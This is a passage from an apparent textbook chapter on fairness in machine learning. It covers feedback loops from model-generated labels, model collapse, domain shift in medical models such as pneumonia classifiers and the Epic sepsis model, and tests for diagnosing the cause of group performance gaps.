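In the loops described so far, people's behaviour linked one round to the next. A model's outputs can also enter the training data directly, for example as automatic labels. These labels can be biased even in a single round of training, and the question is whether the bias grows when each new model learns from the previous model's labels.

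Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, derived a limit for this. In every round, the data gain m examples with human labels and k with labels from the latest model. Suppose B₀ is the share of women in the human labels, B is their share in all the data, and a model trained on those data adds an error δ, so that it labels a share B + δ as women. In the long run, the new examples must have the same share as the existing data:

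B = (m × B₀ + k × (B + δ)) / (m + k)

Solving this gives B = B₀ + (k/m) × δ. The model's own share is δ higher, so

final bias of the model = δ × (m + k)/m

If δ is 2 percentage points, the model ends up 4 points off when half of the new labels are its own and 10 points off when four fifths are. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the bias can't exceed this limit as long as δ doesn't increase as the data grow. Including some human labels in every round therefore keeps the bias from growing indefinitely, but the limit is useful only if δ is small.

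The size of δ depends on how the model turns probabilities into labels. If two thirds of the women in a set of hospital photographs are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them, a model that always gives the most likely answer labels them all nurses, so δ is 33 percentage points. A model that answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time has a δ of zero, but it is right only 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the first model. A developer who cares only about accuracy will therefore choose the model that amplifies the bias.

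Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop on three tasks. In these results, the model supplied four fifths of the new examples:

| Quantity | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|
| Images labelled "dog" (true share 50%) | About 50% | 0.8 points higher |
| People labelled women, in activities where 70% were women | 90% | 97% |
| Quotation marks per text, words drawn at random | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per text, likeliest wording chosen | 2.5 | 5.7 |

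In the second row, 20 of the 27 points of excess were there before any feedback. Activities with mostly men shifted towards even more men. The result in the last row exceeded the predicted limit, probably because the researchers estimated δ from the first model alone and later models could be worse. In the dog experiment, overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points as the data grew, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

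### How rare cases disappear

A generative model can replace the whole example, not just the label. If each model learns only from text or images that the previous one produced, rare kinds of example gradually disappear, a process that researchers call model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, explain this with a model that copies its training data's proportions perfectly. If a dialect makes up a share q of the output and the next model trains on M sentences, then

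chance that the dialect is missing = (1 − q)^M

For q = 0.1% and M = 1,000, this is 37%. Once the dialect is missing, no later model in the chain can produce it. A more common dialect can also disappear, because its share keeps drifting until it reaches 0% or 100%, whereas an area's share in the urn model of policing settled at some random value. A dialect with a 10% share has a 90% chance of eventually vanishing and a 10% chance of becoming the only one left.

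Chance alone works slowly. By a standard approximation, the 10% dialect would take about 650 generations on average to reach 0% or 100% with 1,000 sentences per generation, and longer with more sentences. Real models also make systematic errors, which speed up the change. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small language model on its predecessors' text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Performance declined when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly when they mixed a random 10% of it into every round of training.

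They argue that collapse threatens fairness because rare cases often concern marginalised groups, but they didn't measure any group's results. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) measured these in *Fairness Feedback Loops*. They trained chains of image generators, together with classifiers that learned from the generated images and from the previous classifier's labels. With photographs of celebrities, the less common sex's share of the generated faces fell to 0% within ten generations. With another collection of faces, the images deteriorated but the balance between groups held. With coloured digits, the images came to resemble an 8 without much change in the balance of colours. Collapse therefore doesn't always erase the smaller group, and it is hard to predict when it will.

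These were worst cases, because all the generated data came from the previous model. An even mix of real and generated data slowed the damage considerably. Training the generators on balanced batches also preserved the groups better, though it sometimes reduced accuracy.

### How much the original data protect

The most influential reply to the warnings about collapse is that developers rarely throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared chains that replaced the data in every round with chains that added each new batch to everything before it. Small language models trained on children's stories got worse with replacement but stayed as good or improved slightly with accumulation. (Older language models had written the stories, so even the "original" data were synthetic.)

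They also proved a result for linear models. Call the error after training on the original data 1 unit. With replacement, each round adds another unit, so the error is 10 after ten rounds. With accumulation, each batch is a shrinking part of the data, and the error is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which is 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65.

Whether this counts as avoiding collapse depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues require only that the error stay bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead compares a model with one trained on the same amount of real data. In the linear example, ten batches of real data would reduce the error to about 0.1, so a chain whose error is close to its limit of 1.55 meets the bounded-error definition but falls far short of the real-data comparison. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*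 (2025) also notes that accumulating synthetic data can produce a worse final model than training on the real data alone.

A bounded average error doesn't guarantee a bounded error for small groups either. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on accumulated data to generate faces, the images kept major differences such as sex but lost glasses and accessories. If a model similarly lost traits that matter to a minority, its average loss might hardly change.

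*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports experiments that repeatedly trained language models on synthetic versions of short biographies. Disparities between demographic groups grew well before the usual signs of model collapse appeared, even while the models got better at predicting text. The effect was strongest when models kept training on their own output.

No fixed share of real data is safe for every model. Ten per cent was nearly enough for Shumailov and colleagues' language model, but in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a different kind of generator drifted steadily away from the true data even with 10% fresh examples in each round. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites proofs that even accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and that biased sample selection can speed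 up collapse.

Checking synthetic data before using them can help, for example by keeping only answers that a program has verified. But according to *SynthSentry* (2026), existing remedies assume that the developer controls the loop, knows which model generated the data or has correct labels. Someone who collects text from the web may lack all three. They can still keep an archive of human-made examples from each group and test every new model on it. Testing against the previous model's labels is no substitute. In Wyllie and colleagues' chains of classifiers, such a test showed almost 100% accuracy and no gap between groups, while accuracy on the original labels had fallen by 10 to 15%.

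## Domain shift: models used where or when the data no longer fit

An archive of human-made examples keeps a model from training on its own output, but it still describes the people, instruments and habits of one place and time. Domain shift arises when somebody uses the model elsewhere or later. Unlike sampling bias, it can occur even if the sample matched its source perfectly. For example, even a complete and accurate record of a hospital's patients in 2018 contains nobody with COVID-19.

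### Three ways the data can change

Let P(X, Y) be how often each combination of features X and outcome Y occurs. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

The three standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. A model that predicts heart attacks moves to a town with more old people, but a 70-year-old with a given blood pressure has the same risk in both towns.
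- Label shift: P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. Pneumonia becomes more common in winter, but the lungs of people who have it look the same on an X-ray.
- Concept shift: P(Y | X) changes. A new drug halves the death rate from an infection, so the same blood results now mean a lower risk of death.

The definitions overlap because a label shift also changes P(Y | X). For example, a shadow on the lung is more likely to be pneumonia when pneumonia is common. The term concept shift is most useful for changes that a new prevalence can't explain. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) use the other two terms more broadly, counting a different camera as covariate shift and a different way of assigning diagnoses as label shift. Moving a model to a new site can therefore introduce measurement or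 label bias that the first site did not have.

Suppose a model flags 90% of ill people (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy people (its specificity). It moves from a hospital where 20% of patients are ill to one where 5% are.

| Per 1,000 patients | 20% ill | 5% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Healthy but flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 180/260 = 69% | 45/140 = 32% |

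Both error rates are still 10%, so an audit of them would show no change, even though two out of three alarms are now false.

The type of shift therefore affects which kind of fairness still holds when a model is used in a new setting. A group's false negative rate depends on the mix of features among its ill members. A pure label shift within each group changes the share of members who are ill but not that mix, so the gap in error rates between groups stays the same but calibration does not hold. In a pure covariate shift, a model that gives the right risk for every kind of patient continues to do so, but its error rates can change because the mix of easy and hard cases changes. After a concept shift, neither calibration nor the error gap can be relied on to stay the same.

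### A shift that affects one group

Suppose a model is correct for 92% of patients in each of two groups, and group 2 makes up a tenth of the patients. At a new hospital, its accuracy rises to 93% in group 1 and falls to 77% in group 2. Its average accuracy is now 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 77% = 91.4%. With 1,000 test patients, the standard error of the average is about 0.9 points, so the hospital would probably attribute the 0.6-point fall to chance.

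The new gap between groups follows from the old one:

new gap = old gap + (change in group 2's error rate − change in group 1's error rate)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, study domain shift in a model that predicts whether a chest X-ray is free of disease. On X-rays from Stanford, where they trained it, the model wrongly cleared ill men and ill women about equally often. On X-rays from Boston, that error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving the rate for women 3.2 points higher.

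### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

One reason models fail in new places is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that occurs with the correct answer in the training data but has no inherent connection to it. The model fails where the feature and the answer no longer occur together.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

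A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. As a result, 91% of all the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the others came from NIH. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai one above every NIH one, gives an AUC of 0.861.

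Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, but most parts of an image were enough on their own. Another network made no mistakes in telling apart X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department and on its wards. The emergency department and the wards used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model trained and used in a single hospital can still learn shortcuts.

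To test whether the networks used this information, Zech and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only how the cases were split between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC on X-rays from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
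| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it seemed to do on X-rays from Indiana. The improvement is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the sets were designed to differ in no other way. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so each score in the last column has a margin of error of about 0.09.

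The 34.2% rate was partly due to labelling. At Mount Sinai, a case was labelled as pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, while the other two sites were stricter. Labelling differences between sites can therefore create a shortcut even if the patients are alike.

Testing a model at another hospital reveals only the shortcuts that fail there. For example, patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it, and a model may learn to detect the tube. That shortcut would work in any hospital's archive, but the model would miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

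### The Epic sepsis model and its successor

In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records in more than half of US hospitals, released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic had built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported how Epic's sepsis model had performed in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised an alarm in 18% of all stays but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the alarms were correct.

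Much of this fall in accuracy may have come from the labels, though people often cite it as a case of domain shift. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after clinicians had acted. A model that had learned to detect signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis would do well on Epic's test and badly on Michigan's, even in the same hospital.

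Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train further on data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. For the second row, they set each system's alarm threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

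| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest and highest site | 0.65 and 0.84 | 0.82 and 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, lowest and highest site | 7% and 14% | 13% and 26% |

Version 2 was better at every site, but all four systems had trained it locally, so the comparison can't separate the effect of local training from that of the new design. The results also exclude 10% to 30% of each site's sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available.

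Catching 60% of cases still took a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients or raise many more false alarms. The model did worse at the two sites that consisted only of large referral hospitals, where patients had more complex conditions and tended to develop sepsis later in their stay.

Some of this variation can come from how the outcome is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The same model on the same patients had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

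By August 2025, 95 health care organisations used version 2 and more than 100 still used version 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found the same pattern across several of Epic's prediction tools, which had lower and more variable results in outside tests than in the company's own.

### Fair at one site, unfair at the next

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs taken at 17 US sites. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points at those sites, but 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, certain conditions were more common among them than among US patients of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed. An audit at the US sites would have correctly found the model fair for those sites.

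In their other case, a model that predicted which patients would stay longer than three days was moved from general intensive care to units for heart patients in the same Boston hospital. The gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but people aged 45 to 64 went from being among the worse served in general intensive care to among the better served in the heart units.

Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the model's predictions to equalise error rates between age groups in general intensive care. The accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8, but in the heart units it rose to 11.4. The adjustment compensated for the model's errors on general intensive care patients, and the model made different errors on heart patients.

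Yang and colleagues looked for the same problem on a larger scale. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models covered 16 combinations of a disease and a characteristic such as age or race. Models with a better AUC in Boston generally had a better AUC elsewhere, but fairness did not transfer as well. In five of the 16 combinations, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relation was positive but weak. The correlation between gaps in Boston and elsewhere ranged from 0.98 (fluid around the lungs, by age) to −0.50 (collapsed lung, by sex and race combined).

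The 2026 sepsis studies are more encouraging. At the four health systems, Wong and colleagues found that performance varied with how common sepsis was in a group, but they saw no further sign of a disadvantage by age, sex, race or ethnicity. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC under the definition used in training was 0.92 for Black patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.88 for white patients. But the hospitals had trained the model on their own patients, so these results suggest only that a locally trained model can have small gaps between groups. They don't show whether the gaps would stay small at a new hospital. An AUC also doesn't show how many cases a fixed threshold misses in each group. And the definition counts sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the results leave out cases that doctors overlooked.

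Many developers never check whether their model works on data from elsewhere. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies, of which 27 tested a model at an outside centre. In those tests, accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Only 11 studies compared results across groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five points.

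### Regions and groups in the WILDS tests

*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of ten data sets for testing models under realistic shifts. The table gives five of its results. The last column shows the results for GDRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group.

| Task and score | Comparison | After the shift | After the shift, with GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour in a tissue image, new hospital: accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
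| Land use in later satellite images: accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | 30.8% |
| Wealth from satellite images, new countries: correlation in the worse of urban and rural areas | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Toxic comments: accuracy for the worst-served group mentioned | 92.2% | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Star rating of a review, new reviewers: accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% |

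The comparison score differs by task. For the tumour images, it comes from the training hospitals. For comments and reviews, it is the average over everybody. For the two satellite tasks, it comes from models trained partly on data from the new years or countries and tested under the same new conditions. This last comparison is the most informative because it rules out the possibility that the new cases are just harder.

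WILDS includes data sets with large performance drops and leaves out others where performance held up, so the table shows how bad a shift can be rather than how bad it usually is. Results from a single test site can also mislead. The tumour model averaged 84.9% accuracy at one unfamiliar hospital and 70.3% at another. At the second, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs that differed only in their random starting points, so a developer could have picked a good or a bad version without knowing it.

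These scores are for standard networks of around 2020, so they are a poor guide to how much performance drops in current models. Models trained on much larger and more varied collections may have smaller drops, but their performance can still depend on what those collections contain. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) describes a brain-scan model that performed about equally well across ages, sexes and races in most tests. The main gaps were between makes of scanner, for two kinds of scan, and most of the model's training scans came from Siemens machines. The developers attribute these gaps to realistic variation in the data "rather than systematic model failure", but the model would still work less well for patients scanned on some makes of machine.

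### Reweighting the training data

The importance weights that correct an unbalanced sample can also make training data resemble data from a new site. For a covariate shift, the only data needed from the new site to calculate them are unlabelled records. But the weights work only if P(Y | X) is the same in both places, and they can't make up for kinds of patient missing from the training data.

For a label shift, the weights depend on the new prevalence, which a hospital can estimate from the share of patients the model flags:

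share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

In the example with 90% sensitivity and specificity, a hospital that sees the model flag 14% of patients can calculate that prevalence is 5% without diagnosing anyone. But if a new scanner has raised the false positive rate from 10% to 23%, the model will flag about 26% of patients, and the same formula will give a prevalence of 20%. The hospital would then train the model for a prevalence four times the true one.

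In practice, moving a model to a new setting often breaks both assumptions. In the Colombian skin data, the patients' ages, the conditions at each age and the photographs all changed, so neither kind of weight would have been right. Weighting without a particular target can also do harm. When the WILDS researchers gave every animal species equal weight in a wildlife-camera task, the score at new cameras fell from 31.0 to 26.2, even though that score emphasises rare species.

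### Training for the worst-off group

GDRO protects against a change in the mix of groups. If L_g is the average loss in group g and q_g is that group's share of the use population, then

sum of q_g × L_g ≤ the largest L_g

whatever the shares are. Lowering the largest loss therefore lowers the worst result that any new mix can produce. Take again the drug that group 1 needs at 10 mg and group 2 at 20 mg, for which ordinary training chose 11 mg and GDRO 15 mg. If group 2's share is still 10% at the new site, the average squared losses are 9 and 25, so ordinary training is better. If the share has risen to 50%, they are 41 and 25. The break-even point is 30%.

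The guarantee assumes that the developer has named the right groups and that the cases within each group stay the same. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019) point out that a large neural network can fit every training example almost perfectly. The worst group's training loss is then already close to zero, so GDRO has little left to reduce, but the network still fails on new members of that group. When they combined GDRO with early stopping or a penalty on large parameters, accuracy for the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

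The WILDS results fit this account. GDRO clearly beat ordinary training only on toxic comments, where the test involved the same groups as the training data. It didn't help with new hospitals, countries or cameras, where the cases had changed. Yang and colleagues likewise found that GDRO could close gaps on the Boston X-rays, but a small gap in Boston didn't guarantee a small gap elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues had more success with methods that remove information about patients' age, sex or race from a model's internal features. In tests on outside data, the best of these methods left smaller gaps on average than ordinary training. Picking the model whose features contained the least information about the group also worked better than picking the one with the smallest gap in Boston. This assumes the characteristic is a shortcut. For a disease such as breast cancer, a patient's sex is real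 medical evidence, so removing it would make the model worse.

### Recalibrating or retraining on local data

After a label shift, a hospital can correct each predicted risk directly:

new odds = old odds × (odds of illness at the new site / odds of illness at the old site)

When prevalence falls from 20% to 5%, the odds fall from 1/4 to 1/19, so the correction multiplies the model's predicted odds by about 0.21. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 17%. If the hospital has some patients with known outcomes, it can estimate such a correction from their data instead of calculating it from the prevalences.

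A single adjustment for the whole hospital can't correct for a shift in one group. Suppose prevalence has fallen from 20% to 5% only in group 2, which makes up a tenth of the patients. The overall prevalence is then 18.5%, and the formula changes a predicted risk of 50% to 48% for everyone. The right figures are 50% for group 1 and 17% for group 2. A single adjustment also leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it could not have raised the first sepsis model's AUC of 0.63 at Michigan.

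Retraining on local cases can change the ranking, and even a few cases may improve accuracy substantially. When the WILDS researchers added one tissue slide from the new hospital to 30 from other hospitals, accuracy on the new hospital's remaining slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. None of the special training methods they tried raised accuracy at that hospital as much. However, the model will also learn any label bias in the new hospital's records.

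### Monitoring after deployment

A model that fits the data when it is first used can stop fitting later. The quickest check is to compare incoming patients with those in the training data, which doesn't require outcome data. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) scored patients at several hospitals by how much they differed from the patients used to develop a model. At every hospital, the model's errors increased with this difference. The check can't detect every concept shift. For example, a new drug may change patients' outcomes without changing which patients arrive.

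To detect that, the hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes, but the model's alarms can affect both the outcomes and the records. An alarm may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so the model can appear more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, though recorded sepsis rates didn't change when the hospitals switched versions. Dutta and colleagues avoided it by running the model without showing its scores to clinicians. They calculated its performance every week and found no decline, but they stopped after less than six months, too soon to rule out slower changes.

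Small groups are the hardest to monitor. Suppose a model's false negative rate in one group doubles from 10% to 20%. A hospital would probably notice with data on 100 ill members of the group, because the standard error of a 10% rate is then 3 points. If only five members fall ill each month, collecting 100 cases takes 20 months, and by then the model will have missed about 20 of them instead of 10. Several hospitals could detect the change sooner by pooling their results, provided the same shift has happened at all of them.

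## How to find out which bias causes a gap

A hospital that notices a gap between groups still has to find out what causes it. Suppose an audit looks at 100 people in each group who turned out to have a disease, and finds that a screening model had flagged 90 of them in group A and 75 in group B. The false negative rates are 10% and 25%. Any of the five faults could produce these figures:

- Sampling bias: the false negative rate follows the invented curve 5% + 1/√n, where n is the number of a group's cases in the training data. Group A has 400 cases and group B has 25.
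- Measurement bias: the model flags anyone whose blood test exceeds a threshold, and 90% of ill people in both groups truly exceed it. The test reads 0.6 standard deviations too low for group B, so only 75% of its ill members get a reading above the threshold.
- Label bias: the training records miss a quarter of group B's cases, so the model flags its members only above a true risk of 67% instead of 50%. Fifteen of every 100 cases in group B fall between the two.
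- Feedback loop: only people the model flags get a follow-up test, and the developer retrains it on the results, counting everyone else as healthy. An early version missed a form of the disease that makes up a sixth of the cases in group B and does not occur in group A. Every later version has learned to miss it too.
- Domain shift: the model finds every advanced case and half of the early ones. Where it was trained, a fifth of the cases in each group were early. At the new hospital, half of group B's are.

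A sixth possibility is that nothing is wrong with the data. If half of group B's cases had been early at the first hospital too, the same gap would have appeared there, because early cases are harder to detect. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) analyses six ways in which groups can differ. In all six, even the best possible model may perform better for some groups than for others.

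### Why the same data can support opposite explanations

Suppose that among patients with the same signs on an X-ray, the records list 40% of group A and 30% of group B as ill. The records may be right, and these signs may mean a lower risk in group B. Or 40% may be ill in both groups, and the records may miss a quarter of group B's cases. Both explanations predict the same records, so adding more patients' records of this kind can't show which is right. A model should give group B a lower risk only if the first explanation is true.

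Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, represent such explanations with causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing directly influences another. In their simplest diagram for medical images, the true condition Y produces signs of disease in the image, D, and also leads to the recorded label Y*. Group membership A leaves its own signs in the image, G, such as skin colour or the marks of a local scanner. A model that has D then learns nothing more about the label from G:

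P(Y* | D, G) = P(Y* | D)

An additional arrow from A can break this equality in three ways.

| Extra arrow | Meaning | A difference the model should use | A difference it should not use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → Y | The disease is more common in one group | Alzheimer's disease is more common in old age | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease appears in each racial group |
| A → D | The same disease looks different | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their tissue density differs | Some regions send patients for ultrasound at a later stage |
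| A → Y* | The same signs get a different label | Doctors consider age when telling osteoporosis from similar conditions | Labelling software reads English reports better than Spanish ones |

The data alone can't separate the third column from the fourth. Jones and colleagues argue that opposing causal models can be built to fit any data set equally well, so they advise developers to identify the likely causal arrow and decide with medical and ethical experts whether the difference should persist where the model will be used before choosing a remedy.

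The three arrows match the five biases only loosely. A → Y* covers label bias, and A → D covers a scanner that works differently for one group. But A → Y can reflect a real difference, selection into the sample or a change of hospital. A feedback loop needs a separate copy of the diagram for each round, because these diagrams can't contain loops.

Discovering that a model uses signs of a patient's sex or race does little to show which bias causes a gap. According to *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), any of the three arrows would make an ordinarily trained classifier use these signs.

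The same difficulty arose in the dispute over underdiagnosis in chest X-rays. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that the labels in one of the collections listed no disease for 7% of white women over 40 and 21% of Black women under 40. Applying one threshold to both groups could therefore produce a gap even without the label errors discussed earlier.

Researchers can check some explanations without collecting new data. Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population so that it resembles one group in some respect, then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population and on that group. In the example of early and advanced cases, the hospital could weight group A's cases so that early cases make up half the total weight. The model would then find 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 100% = 75% of them, the same as in group B, so the mix of stages would account for the whole gap. If it found 85%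 instead, the mix would account for only 5 of the 15 points.

When Pfohl and colleagues tried this reweighting on US census data, differences in people's recorded features explained more of the racial gaps in predicting income than in predicting who had public health insurance. But if a model detects early cases badly because its training data had too few of them, reweighting will still attribute the gap to the mix of stages. The method also assumes the labels are correct.

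### A test for each fault

More decisive tests change one part of the process and leave the rest alone.

| Suspected fault | Test | Result that supports it | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias (too few cases) | Train with more and more cases from group B, keeping group A's number fixed | Group B's error rate falls and the gap narrows | Group B's error rate stays flat |
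| Measurement bias | Measure the same people with a second, more accurate instrument | The first instrument's errors differ between groups, and the new readings narrow the gap | Its errors are similar in both groups, and the gap stays |
| Label bias | Have experts relabel a random subset of each group without seeing the old labels | Label error rates differ between groups, and correcting the labels changes the gap | Label error rates are similar, and the gap stays |
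| Feedback loop | Make a small share of decisions at random, and train a second model on the resulting records | The second model has a smaller gap than one trained on the same number of ordinary records | Both models have the same gap |
| Domain shift | Run the unchanged model on new cases from the training site and from another site or time | The gap is much larger at the other site or time | The gap is the same in both |

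If a shortage of cases caused the gap in the opening example, raising the number of group B cases from 25 to 100 would cut the group's false negative rate from 25% to 15%. If the blood test caused the gap, the rate would stay near 25%.

It makes sense to have experts relabel some of the test cases first, because the other tests also count errors against the labels, and biased labels could distort all their results. The experts need to check people recorded as healthy as well as those recorded as ill, or they will miss ill people recorded as healthy.

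A flat learning curve rules out a simple shortage of cases, but not selection that depends on the outcome, as with the cough patients who stayed at home. To detect such selection, the hospital has to examine some people who never entered its data.

The second instrument should also show how large the random errors are, even if they are equally large in both groups. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that random error alone can create a gap when the groups' true averages differ, and an auditor who looked only for an offset would miss it. In the earlier oximeter example, random error reduced the learned effect of each lost point of oxygen saturation from 3 percentage points of risk to 2.4. For a group whose average saturation is 2 points below the overall average, the model would then underestimate risk by an average of 2 × (3 − 2.4) = 1.2 percentage points.

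Agreement between experts is a limited check on labels, because experts can make the same mistake. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that radiologists' disagreement about chest X-rays was not disproportionately high for any group, and concludes that label noise was probably not a major cause of the model's gaps. This is reasonable evidence against careless or uncertain labelling, but radiologists would also agree if they all overlooked the same sign in the same group.

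A small gap doesn't prove that the labels are correct either. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, deliberately mislabelled 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy, trained models on these labels and tested them on correct ones. They did this for 11 pairings of a medical image dataset with a characteristic such as sex. Accuracy fell significantly only where a program could easily recognise the group from the image. It could tell men from women almost perfectly in chest X-rays, with an AUC of at least 0.98, but poorly in photographs of the retina (0.64). Where a model can't recognise the group, it applies what it learned from the correctly labelled group to everybody, which largely hides the mislabelling.

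Random decisions can also reveal unequal testing by doctors. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) points out that such testing can bias labels before any model exists. To distinguish this from a feedback loop, the hospital could compare a model trained on records from before the system came into use with later versions. If the model trained on the older records also has the gap, the loop did not create it, though it may be sustaining it.

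For domain shift, the comparison between sites needs enough cases from each group at both sites. A gap between sites can also have several causes. *On Biases in a UK Biobank-based Retinal Image Classification Model* (2024) found that a model's AUC varied by over 10% between the centres where people had their eyes photographed, although the centres were evenly represented. This makes a shortage of images from particular centres a less likely cause, but the people, cameras or labels may have differed.

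### How far tests got with one gap in chest X-rays

In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tried several such tests on models that look for disease in chest X-rays. These models often perform differently for men and women, and some researchers suspected that breast tissue was obscuring women's lungs. Weng and colleagues used about 300,000 X-rays from two public collections, one from the NIH and one from Stanford called CheXpert.

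Researchers first trained models on data with 0%, 50% or 100% women. In the NIH data, models detected a collapsed lung better in men even when all the training images were of women, so a shortage of women could not explain that gap. The share of women did affect the results for some other diseases.

In CheXpert, the same disease was easier to detect in women. If a basic difference between male and female bodies caused the gap, it should have favoured the same sex in both collections. Weng and colleagues also cut off the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. The models got slightly worse for both sexes, but the gap remained.

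The most informative test was to swap the collections used for training and testing. Models showed a large gap whenever they were tested on NIH images, whichever collection they were trained on. The NIH patients, images or labels were therefore a more likely cause than the training data.

Label errors can cause a gap. Weng and colleagues chose one image per patient, either at random or by preferring images labelled as diseased. Models did much better with the second method, which the researchers interpret as evidence that many "no finding" labels are wrong. But preferring diseased images also removes from the healthy class any patient who had the disease at another time, and these patients may be the hardest to classify, so the improvement is weaker evidence of label errors than it seems.

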